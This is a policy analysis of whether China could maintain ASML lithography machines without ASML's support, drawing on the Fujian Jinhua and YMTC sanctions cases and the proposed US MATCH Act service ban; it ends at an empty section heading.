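Edison Alameda supports EUV machines at a customer's site in Arizona, and ASML uses his job to describe how the work is organised. First-line engineers work on the machine in the cleanroom and try to fix the fault. If they can't, second-line engineers, who know one or two modules in more depth, step in. Alameda specialises in positioning, which covers the stages. The teams hand over every 12 hours with a written report on each problem. They solve about 95% of problems locally and take the rest to ASML's regional network.

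"Locally" here means by ASML's own local staff, so the 95% doesn't measure what a customer could do alone. But according to the Taipei Times, ASML offers some customers, including TSMC, joint service contracts under which they do some routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. Nobody has published a list of those tasks. The training ASML gives customers' engineers suggests that the most experienced chipmakers could do more than their contracts require.

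The contract is the weakest of the barriers to working without ASML. It binds TSMC, which wants to keep buying machines, but someone who had obtained a machine illegally would ignore it.

Skill is a bigger obstacle, but people can learn it or an employer can hire people who have it. ASML says that chatbots already help its engineers search its knowledge base and that AI helps predict failures, but that newer and more complex systems such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise". A team without ASML's records of past faults would have to diagnose many faults from scratch. It could probably do that for common problems, given enough time and enough broken parts to learn from.

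Software is harder to judge. A diverted machine would arrive with its software installed, so the owner wouldn't need to write any to switch it on. The owner would have trouble later, with passwords, diagnostic tools and updates. ASML also keeps changing its machines. In 2018 it was managing around 6,000 engineering changes a year across all its products, according to DHL's *Focus on the details*. A spare part built this year may need newer software than the version on a machine that ASML last updated three years ago.

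Parts, especially those that wear out regularly, are the strongest barrier. ASML says it meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours by keeping stocks close to its customers. Some of its warehouses have cleanrooms where staff prepare components for delivery. That speed depends on a worldwide supply chain, and ASML says about 80% of what goes into its machines comes from outside suppliers. A covert owner would have to buy from those suppliers undetected, take parts from another machine, or make copies.

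ASML's experience with its own old machines gives some idea of how hard copying is. The company introduced the PAS 5500 in the early 1990s and wants to keep it running until at least 2035. Suppliers have stopped supporting some components, and engineers who knew the design have retired. ASML has therefore spent about ten years recovering lost documentation, reverse-engineering parts and redesigning electronics. This has worked, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. But ASML designed the PAS 5500, can still call on many of the original suppliers, and is copying technology that is over 30 years old. A state with an EUV machine would have none of those advantages, though it might have a larger budget.

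Servicing is also a large business. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales and 26% more than the year before. So ASML has a commercial reason to do the work itself, apart from any technical or security reason. Customers may depend on ASML partly because of how it prefers to sell its services, but an outsider can't tell how much.

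### Remote monitoring and remote shut-off

ASML's lithography machines constantly produce data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust parts). Support engineers use it to monitor a machine's condition and plan repairs before something fails. When a machine in Arizona goes down, Alameda reads the data traces remotely while colleagues work in the cleanroom. ASML also has software that compares a machine's performance with what it should achieve and shows where the fab is losing output.

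Much less is public about who controls the connection. "Remotely" can mean from a nearby office as well as from Veldhoven. ASML says it cannot see its customers' proprietary data, which would include the designs of the chips they print. Alameda has to ask the customer for extra time on a machine and justify the request. Both points suggest that the customer decides much of what ASML can see and when.

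If a machine normally sends data, ASML should notice when the data stops, which could support its assurance that it knows where its machines are. But machines also go offline for ordinary reasons, such as a long repair or a move, and a customer involved in the diversion could offer one of these as an explanation.

The reports that ASML can switch machines off date from May 2024. The Taipei Times reported that American officials had asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to two unnamed people, ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable",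 because such a sophisticated plant depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis.

How the shut-off works is unclear. The Taipei Times story links it to the regular servicing and updates the machines need. The technology news site TNW (2024), summarising the same Bloomberg report, says ASML could do it through software updates during maintenance. TNW adds that a kill switch could well be somewhere in the millions of lines of code in ASML's machines, but that is a guess. Both articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so TNW's does not independently confirm the Taipei Times story. Neither describes a case of ASML using the shut-off.

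Whether the switch could stop a diverted machine depends on how it works. If ASML has to send a command or an update, the owner can block it by unplugging the network cable and refusing updates. That would also cut off remote help, but someone hiding a machine from ASML could hardly ask for help anyway. A program that stopped the machine unless ASML renewed its permission every few weeks would be a much stronger safeguard, because it would work offline. Neither article mentions such a program.

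The reported switch was also meant for a different situation, an invasion of Taiwan. ASML would then know which machines to disable, and they would probably still be online when the order came. It could act within hours, long before the droplet generators gave out. The invaders might also seize the nearby warehouses full of spare parts, in which case the lack of new deliveries would take longer to have an effect. ASML would not have the same chance to disable a machine that had left its fab in crates months earlier. In either case, switching a machine off would leave all its hardware in place for someone to take apart.

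### A machine to study

All of this assumes that the owner wants to print a lot of wafers. The argument that EUV machines are useless without ASML's engineers is much weaker if the owner is a government that would accept long stoppages to learn how to build its own machines.

ASML's own history supports the objection. The light source in its first prototype, released in 2010, delivered one watt. ASML says this was enough for customers "to begin exploring EUV". Production began in earnest at 250 watts and 125 wafers an hour. If exposure time is inversely proportional to the light's power, a one-watt source would print about one wafer every two hours. That is far too slow for a factory, but a dozen wafers a day would be enough for a research group to test photoresists and reticles.

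Parts would also last longer in a machine that was rarely used. A droplet generator with 700 hours of life would last almost a year at two hours a day, if stopping and restarting it did little harm. On older machines the fab had to power the system down to refill the tin, so restarts were at least routine. The collector would last for years at that rate. An owner could also try making generators domestically. A copy that lasted 100 hours, as ASML's did in 2014, would be good enough for experiments, though a production machine would need 88 of them a year.

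An owner who never switched the machine on would not need spare parts, hydrogen or ASML staff. Engineers could measure the parts, copy the layout of the vessel, analyse the mirror coatings and read the suppliers' names on the components. They would learn less about how to make those parts. Cutting up a mirror would show its layers and their thickness but not how ZEISS deposits them so evenly, and examining a droplet generator removed from the machine would not reveal the settings that kept its drops on target.

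Some of the most useful knowledge comes only from a working machine. ASML found by experiment that flattening the tin drop before the main laser pulse produces more light, and it had to develop new ways of driving the plasma at each increase in power. Engineers with a running machine could record the timing of the pulses, the flow of hydrogen and how the software corrects for heat. They would first have to install the machine and keep its light source running, if only for a few hours at a time. They would need fewer people and parts than a fab does, and could wait months for each repair.

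The need for maintenance is therefore a strong barrier to printing advanced chips in volume, but it would do little to prevent someone from printing a few test wafers. Engineers who only wanted to take a machine apart might learn nearly as much from an old or broken one, which ASML's customers would value least.

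## Two Chinese chipmakers that lost their foreign service engineers

Two Chinese memory makers lost their suppliers' engineers almost overnight, which makes them the best available test of the claim that a fab can't work without those engineers. Fujian Jinhua was still building up production when the engineers left in 2018, and it shut down within months. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) lost its American suppliers' engineers in 2022 and had a bad year, but by mid-2026 it was the world's third-largest supplier of flash memory by volume.

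### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company founded in 2016, planned to make DRAM in Jinjiang, on China's south-eastern coast. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, provided the manufacturing know-how under a development agreement. By the autumn of 2018, Jinhua had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) puts the line's output at 5,000 usable wafers a month, a twelfth of Jinhua's target of 60,000. According to CDRinfo, trial production was not due to start until the end of the year, so these wafers were probably for development.

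On 30 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a special licence. The department's announcement, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), described the company as "nearing completion of substantial production capacity". The Justice Department also accused Jinhua and UMC of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker.

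Staff from Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, left Jinhua on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. KLA-Tencor (now KLA), which makes inspection machines, and Lam Research, which makes etching machines, recalled their engineers too. ASML followed within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees found out only after the engineers had gone.

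The 2018 listing mainly covered goods, and the American rule on support by US persons came four years later. The listing even allowed some shipments already on their way to a port when it took effect (GovInfo, 2018). But an engineer who explains how to run an American machine may be passing on controlled technology, which is presumably why the American suppliers withdrew their engineers. ASML, as a Dutch company, had a less obvious legal reason to leave.

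UMC's withdrawal may have hurt Jinhua more, because UMC's engineers knew how to use all the machines together to make a memory chip, while the equipment makers' engineers knew their own machines. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua. *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang, 2019) reports that it also idled the project's equipment at its fab in Taiwan. UMC had sent about 300 engineers to Jinjiang. By late January 2019 more than 200 had gone home, most of them on UMC's advice, according to a Financial Times story carried by BusinessDay. An American official quoted in the story thought the Taiwanese engineers feared the legal risks.

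The pilot line kept running after the engineers left. In November, Jinhua planned to continue production and was looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea, while Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, kept delivering. In January, people familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that production would end by March because the plant was running out of imported materials. They also thought that losing UMC's people had left Jinhua short of experience in raising production. Jinhua seems to have kept the line going for about three months without its suppliers' engineers, and the immediate cause of the shutdown was a shortage of materials.

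Activity resumed at the plant in 2022 with help from Huawei, a Chinese technology company also on the Entity List. Lu reports in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* that Huawei engineers were arriving to help restart production and that the plant was being refitted to make logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. Design & Reuse's *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (2022) adds that construction had resumed. Both articles relay Nikkei's reporting, so they don't independently confirm each other.

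According to KrASIA's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, Huawei has hired hundreds of engineers who had worked at companies including Applied Materials and KLA, and it sends them to help its manufacturing partners across China. If Jinhua received such a team, former employees of its old suppliers may have replaced the engineers those suppliers withdrew.

UMC pleaded guilty in the American criminal case in 2020, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, too late to save its original plan. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, attributes China's memory output to YMTC, CXMT (which makes DRAM), the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, and "a few smaller fabs". Jinhua, once one of China's three hopes for a national memory champion, can be at most one of those smaller fabs. It is unclear how many logic chips it makes,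 if any.

### YMTC

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the kind of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. Its memory cells are stacked in layers, and more layers mean more storage on each chip. In 2022 YMTC had about 6,000 staff and was already selling chips in volume and preparing a 232-layer one. US rules issued that October restricted equipment and support for Chinese production of NAND with 128 layers or more.

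YMTC had anticipated something like this. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 report from a Washington think tank, cites Nikkei Asia's finding that by May 2021 more than 800 YMTC staff had spent two years working full time to remove American technology from the company's supply chain. They set up partnerships with Chinese equipment makers. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC also identified the foreign companies that supplied its American equipment makers, so that it could buy from them directly.

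The American suppliers left YMTC about as fast as they had left Jinhua. Within a week of the new rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling staff out or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that four suppliers stopped selling YMTC new machines and supporting the ones it had. Elsewhere in China, KLA stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips and Lam removed its American engineers, S&P Global reports. Lam had nearly 1,000 employees in the country at the end of 2020 and later laid some of them off, according to Yuan.

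Benzinga, summarising the Financial Times, reports that YMTC's own American employees in core technical posts also had to leave, including some who had been key to the company's breakthroughs. Its longstanding chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down before the rules were introduced.

The withdrawal was less complete than these reports suggest. ASML was the fourth supplier to stop work with YMTC, but it had told only its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Fortune (2024) reported in March that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, American companies could also legally supply some equipment from factories abroad, even to customers on the Entity List, if no US persons took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. It is unclear whether YMTC got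 help that way.

In December 2022 YMTC joined Jinhua on the Entity List. The research firm TrendForce warned in *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) that YMTC might have to leave the 3D NAND flash market by 2024 because parts and technical support from its American partners would be hard to get.

For a while this looked right. YMTC dropped its plans for the 232-layer chip, at least temporarily. Clarke relayed a report that YMTC was laying off up to 10% of its staff. Pan reported in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC slashes equipment orders amid US sanctions* that the company had cut its orders from Naura by up to 70%.

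But the whole memory industry was in a slump at the time, and Micron, which was not under sanctions, also planned to cut a tenth of its workforce. The Naura cut is hard to interpret because a company replacing American machines should have been buying more Chinese ones. Either YMTC no longer needed the extra capacity, or the Chinese machines were little use without American ones beside them. Without output figures for those months, it is impossible to say how much production YMTC lost because the engineers left.

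Its recovery is much better documented. By the autumn of 2023, according to press reports cited by CSIS, YMTC was restarting advanced production with Dutch and Japanese equipment, American machines it already owned, improved Chinese ones and government subsidies. The South China Morning Post reported that it was also working with Chinese equipment makers on substitutes for parts that wear out in its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place during etching and other steps.

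At the end of 2024, YMTC's two fabs could process 160,000 wafers a month, with another 65,000 due in 2025, according to analysts' figures that TrendForce cited from Reuters. In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 16.5% of the world's NAND, more than Micron or Japan's Kioxia, according to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (Kwon, 2026). It ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products that data centres buy. Kwon credits part of its progress to making memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonding them, which has helped YMTC add layers with its existing equipment.

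DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026) reports that YMTC made a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than it had earned in all previous years combined. High memory prices probably explain much of that margin, so the shipments are better evidence that its fabs are working well. According to Wang's *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (2026), the company now wants to be the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027.

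YMTC still depends on foreign equipment to make its advanced NAND, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing factories. At least 30% would still come from abroad.

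### Why one shut down and the other grew

The biggest difference is probably how far along each company was. YMTC's machines were already installed and adjusted, and thousands of its own employees worked with them every day. When the Americans left, those employees had to keep a working process going. Jinhua had to multiply its output by twelve with a process it had only begun to learn, and most of the people who could teach it went home.

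YMTC also had more than three years to prepare. It is unclear how many spare parts it had stored by October 2022, but its efforts to replace worn Lam parts suggest that the stock would not last indefinitely. Jinhua was still relying on new deliveries. Applied Materials had sent it components less than six weeks before the ban.

By 2022, Chinese chipmakers also had more sources of help. According to an academic estimate that CSIS cites, Chinese equipment makers raised their share of the domestic market from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, though mostly with equipment for older kinds of chips. Several industry sources told CSIS that South Korean companies were supplying parts to replace American ones and training Chinese staff in maintenance. One source called the illegal diversion of parts and materials to advanced Chinese fabs "rampant". Others agreed that third parties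 were diverting parts but said the rumours about complete machines were false, and CSIS had no proof either way.

Working with Jinhua was also riskier than working with YMTC. Jinhua and its main partner faced criminal charges, which gave Taiwanese and European companies a reason to keep away even where export rules might have let them stay. YMTC faced severe trade restrictions but could still do business with many non-American suppliers.

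### How far this applies to EUV

Neither company had an EUV machine, and both lost parts and new equipment along with the engineers. Jinhua is therefore weak evidence that engineers are indispensable, because the lack of materials could have closed the plant even if every engineer had stayed. YMTC is a more informative case because it recovered after losing its American suppliers' engineers, parts and new machines all at once. An established fab can evidently manage without those suppliers' regular help.

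It could do so partly because most types of chip equipment have more than one maker. A fab that can't buy from Lam or Applied Materials can try Tokyo Electron in Japan, or Naura and AMEC in China. The machines aren't interchangeable, and switching means adjusting the process around the new one, but engineers who know similar equipment are available. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so a covert owner would have to find people who had worked on ASML's.

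When an etching machine breaks down in a large fab, engineers can also compare it with dozens of similar ones or take a part from one of them. The owner of a single EUV machine could do neither. A collector mirror or a droplet generator is also much harder to copy than a chuck for an etching machine.

On the other hand, YMTC's recovery shows that such problems can sometimes be solved. TrendForce's forecast was reasonable in December 2022 but proved wrong within about a year. YMTC had money, government support and a strong reason to find substitutes, as would a Chinese EUV project.

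The closest parallel to a diverted EUV machine is the equipment YMTC never got to use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chipmaker Asks Suppliers to Buy Back Banned Fab Tools* reports that YMTC had acquired new machines for its 232-layer chip but could not install and use them after the suppliers stopped work, so it asked the suppliers to buy them back. YMTC was an experienced chipmaker with its own buildings, thousands of staff and legal title to the machines. It may have wanted the money more than the machines during a slump, and a government that wanted to study them would have kept them. Still, YMTC kept old machines running without their makers but was prepared to give up new ones that, like a smuggled EUV machine, had arrived uninstalled.

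## Older ASML machines in China and the proposed ban on servicing them

When YMTC lost its American suppliers' engineers in 2022, ASML told only its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Its other engineers still maintain DUV machines in China, so the country's established fabs have not had to run them without ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could force several of those fabs to do so. Much of the debate over the bill is about how long a fab can keep its machines running without ASML's help.

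### The machines and the people who look after them

Counts of DUV machines in China are rough. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says Chinese chipmakers have been able to import hundreds of older models. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a Hong Kong news agency's figure of 95 DUV machines imported in 2025. Some of these may have come from Nikon or Canon, which also make DUV machines.

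China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025 according to a question in the Dutch parliament, but 27% according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The first figure is probably China's share of machine sales and the second its share of all revenue, including servicing. China's share of machine sales fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce.

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how the servicing works. ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and swap parts. Most of these field service engineers are Chinese and were hired in China. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands or elsewhere for some of the harder jobs. Equipment makers also commonly use subcontractors,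 which in China would be Chinese companies.

ChinaTalk says that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income. That figure is too high for ASML, which earned about a quarter of its 2025 revenue from service and upgrades worldwide.

### Which parts and services need a Dutch licence

Dutch export law treats parts specially designed for the controlled machines differently from generic ones. A kit that makes a controlled immersion machine faster would normally need a licence, while a standard valve or cable that fits many kinds of equipment probably wouldn't. It is often hard to tell from a customs record alone which kind of part was shipped.

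The rules seem to be looser for labour. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs even when they could no longer sell the same model there. In answers to parliament in May 2026, the Dutch trade minister wrote that the MATCH Act could require companies to get a licence to maintain advanced equipment for certain customers, which suggests that they generally don't need one now (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). An engineer who brought a controlled part or controlled software would still need a licence for that item.

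Much therefore depends on how ASML classifies what it ships, because it can send a part that isn't on any export control list without asking the Dutch government to approve the customer.

### Nieuwsuur's five shipments

In autumn 2025, the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur asked ASML about this kind of trade. Nieuwsuur had export data on five shipments of ASML products in 2024 to Chinese customers that, according to its own research, had ties to China's defence industry. The public broadcaster NOS (2025) published the correspondence without the names of the customers or products.

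ASML replied on 7 November that the list contained "older, generic parts and materials" (in translation) that needed no licence under any export control or sanction. It would not comment on the customers because it never shares information about other companies. It added that a supplier cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should face export controls, since national security is a matter for governments.

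ASML did not answer several of Nieuwsuur's questions. The programme had asked whether ASML knew of the customers' ties to the defence industry, whether a lithography machine needed these parts to work, and whether ASML supplied Chinese military research institutes. It had also asked whether ASML would see any obstacle to selling a product that was on neither the European nor the Dutch list and contained no American parts. When Nieuwsuur asked whether ASML felt responsible for deliveries that could strengthen China's armed forces, the company again referred to the government's decisions. It said it exports only what needs no licence or already has one.

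The exchange doesn't show that any export was illegal. If ASML's description is right, the shipments weren't diversion either, because no rule barred these customers from receiving the goods. That description is hard to check without the product names, and ASML was judging its own shipments. But even by ASML's account, a company with links to the Chinese military could buy parts from ASML without Dutch approval. Generic parts can also be essential even if they aren't on a control list, since a broken valve can stop a machine.

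ASML also told Nieuwsuur that the machines it supplies to China are old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. They cannot make the very latest chips, but fabs can still use them to print advanced ones by multi-patterning. ChinaTalk says ASML is servicing machines in fabs known to produce advanced chips.

### Repairs and upgrades without ASML

A Chinese fab could also look elsewhere for parts. The light in a DUV machine comes from an excimer laser, which uses up its gas and eventually needs replacing. The usual suppliers are ASML's Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, but ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese substitute. It also says that unauthorised companies making and selling parts from leaked designs are "rampant" in the chip industry. Industry sources likewise told CSIS that parts reach advanced Chinese fabs through third parties.

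These accounts describe a market in general terms. ChinaTalk does not name a fab that has repaired its ASML machines this way, or report how well the machines worked afterwards. To judge a repair or an upgrade, an engineer would want the machine's overlay, wafers per hour and availability from before and after the work. Fabs have good reasons to keep these figures private, because publishing them could expose a supplier and attract new controls.

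FDD Action says that Chinese chipmakers upgrade the older DUV machines they import. ASML also sells upgrades, so an upgraded machine in a Chinese fab doesn't prove that the work was done without ASML. Whether a fab can upgrade without ASML matters a great deal for mid-range machines, which have worse overlay than the best models. A fab that could close that gap with parts from other suppliers would have a machine that it cannot easily buy.

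Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, has taken over teams from older Chinese lithography firms, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, and leads a Chinese programme to produce immersion DUV machines. TrendForce, citing The Information, reports that the programme aims to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to get the first ones. Even if the programme meets its 2027 target, it will make only about a fifth as many DUV machines that year as China imported in 2025.

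Engineers who can build an immersion machine can presumably repair many of the faults in an old ASML one, although ASML's design, parts and software differ from their own.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and two senators, one from each party, introduced a companion bill. They complain that American equipment makers have obeyed strict rules since 2022 while Dutch and Japanese competitors have kept selling and servicing. One supporter accuses foreign suppliers of free riding on American controls in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, 2026).

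The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), works in stages:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the equipment that China cannot make in volume at a comparable standard, and the Chinese fabs to restrict. All immersion DUV machines go on the list, whatever their overlay.
2. American diplomats ask the countries that make such equipment to adopt matching controls on sales and servicing.
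3. After 150 days, officials either certify to Congress that these countries have done so or name the ones that haven't.
4. For the countries they name, officials extend American controls to the equipment itself, block exports to the listed fabs and require a licence for servicing there, which they would refuse.

The restricted fabs include those of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong. The definition also covers any Chinese maker of chip equipment, so it would apply to companies trying to replace ASML as well as to ASML's customers. Fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China, such as the existing plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

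"Servicing" covers almost everything a field service engineer does, in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice. Under this definition, ASML could not avoid the ban by having its engineers guide a Chinese technician remotely through a headset.

American jurisdiction over a Dutch machine depends on what the machine contains and how it was made. The bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, so the 25% threshold that put SMIC's EUV order outside American jurisdiction would no longer apply. It also covers products that depend on American technology or software, and products containing chips made with American equipment. Almost every modern lithography machine would meet at least one of these conditions. According to ChinaTalk, a company that ignored the rules could face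 fines, seizure of its assets or loss of access to American technology.

The House softened these terms early on. In April, Baumgartner offered a replacement text in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and in June he proposed adding a similar version to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The June version differs from the original in several ways:

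| | Original bill, April 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences to export listed equipment | refused | refused unless there is a strong case |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | needs a licence, which officials refuse | needs a licence |

The last row matters most for machines already in China. A licence requirement would let officials approve some repairs and refuse others, so its effect would depend on who ran the Commerce Department. The June text is not entirely clear on this point. A passage about reports to Congress calls for officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", which could refer to the strict test for exports in the item before it.

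### Where the bill stands

By July, Congress was moving to put the MATCH Act and two other export control bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in the autumn during a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of its AI chips.

Reports conflicted in the last days before the defence bill came out. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three bills, and that his was the last approval they needed. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on the morning of 8 December, reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad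 and might have to wait until the following year.

Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who had endorsed the original bill, told them that this version was weaker. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. His summary covers exports but not how much of the servicing clause survived.

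As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against it.

### Would the machines stop?

Supporters of a service ban argue that DUV machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them. FDD Action says that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think all the affected tools could be inoperable within a year, but it doesn't explain how they reached that estimate. Besides being sooner, the outcome these experts predict is more severe, because an obsolete machine can still print chips.

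ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop running. If ASML left China, most of the engineers who fix its machines would stay, and Chinese fabs could hire them at higher salaries. American law can make ASML stop work, but it would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese engineer in Shanghai who had moved to SMIC. These engineers would still know how to do the routine work, but they would lose access to ASML's current software, its fault records and the colleagues who handle problems local staff can't solve.

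Parts are a bigger problem. ChinaTalk says nobody seems to know how the bill would affect their supply, and finds it too vague to say whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers. The April substitute suggests these deliveries could be restricted, because it lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers among the components that officials should consider restricting. Cymer is an American company, so the United States can control its exports without claiming new authority over foreign companies.

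A fab with many DUV machines could keep some of them running by taking parts from others. This helps when machines fail for different reasons, but much less when the same part, such as the laser, wears out in all of them. How quickly output fell could therefore depend on the quality of Chinese lasers.

Fabs could also stockpile machines and parts before a ban took effect. The bill warns that China may use any extension to buy more equipment. If imports continued at the 2025 rate, about 40 more DUV machines would arrive in 150 days and about 60 in 240 days. Spare parts are smaller and cheaper, and a fab could buy several years' supply of some of them in that time.

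A service ban is more likely to degrade the machines slowly than to stop them suddenly. Overlay would probably suffer before basic operation did, because keeping layers aligned to within a nanometre or two takes more careful calibration than printing at all. A fab might then have to move its worst machines to simpler chips. That would hurt AI chip production, which relies on multi-patterning, so the ban could achieve much of what its supporters want even if every machine kept running.

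### Objections to the bill

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country is responsible for its own export controls, and a ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. European and Dutch rules are neutral between countries and require officials to judge each application on its merits. Refusing almost every Chinese application would conflict with both principles. The government says it shares the concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but prefers narrow measures aimed at specific risks.

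The economic objection is that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That would be most of what it sold in China in 2025. Suppliers could also lose orders for parts and service, although Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026) says the effect on them isn't yet known. Members of the Dutch parliament asked twice whether a ban would force ASML to break its contracts to maintain machines it has already sold, and the minister didn't answer directly either time.

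In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), the minister explained that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and that Beijing has announced a list of organisations and people who help carry out such laws. ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing a machine at SMIC and Chinese penalties for refusing. The minister said that European law offers some protection against such laws, but would not say whether the Dutch government would use it.

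CSIS adds that YMTC and CXMT rely heavily on ASML's equipment, so a sudden end to servicing could cut the supply of memory chips during a worldwide shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. CSIS also expects a ban to speed up China's efforts to build its own machines, as does ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, though ASML has an obvious interest in that argument. China was already trying to replace foreign machines before the bill, but losing access to ASML's would give its chipmakers a stronger reason to accept worse Chinese ones.

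European allies have defied American sanctions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the work to resume, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch are less likely to resist this time because they see less at stake for their own security and have already accepted some American claims over chip equipment.

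### How long the dependence lasts

Chinese fabs have had years to learn how to maintain DUV machines, and many of the people who maintain them are Chinese. If ASML stopped servicing the machines, the fabs would probably need its help with routine maintenance for only a short time. They would depend on foreign parts for longer, perhaps a few years for the parts that are hardest to copy. Their dependence on foreign suppliers for new machines has lasted longest. CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography production meets only about 1% of the country's needs, despite heavy government support.

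These estimates are for an industry with hundreds of machines, and each of its advantages is smaller or missing for EUV. ASML has no officially acknowledged EUV machines to service in China, so it has no local EUV staff for a Chinese owner to hire away, and the engineers would have to come from fabs or laboratories abroad. Old parts are also much scarcer because so few EUV machines have gone out of use, although the team behind a Chinese EUV prototype reportedly found second-hand parts.

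A DUV fab can also experiment with copied parts at less risk. If it has fifty machines and a copied part damages one, it loses 2% of its capacity and learns from the failure. A fab with a single EUV machine could lose all its EUV capacity the same way.

Some skills carry over from DUV to EUV machines, such as maintaining the stages and correcting overlay. If a service ban put ASML's engineers in China out of work, some of them would be useful to a Chinese EUV project. The ban is meant to make China's DUV machines wear out, but it could also make it easier to recruit people to develop the EUV machines that China still can't buy.

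## The 2026 American allegation that an EUV machine reached China

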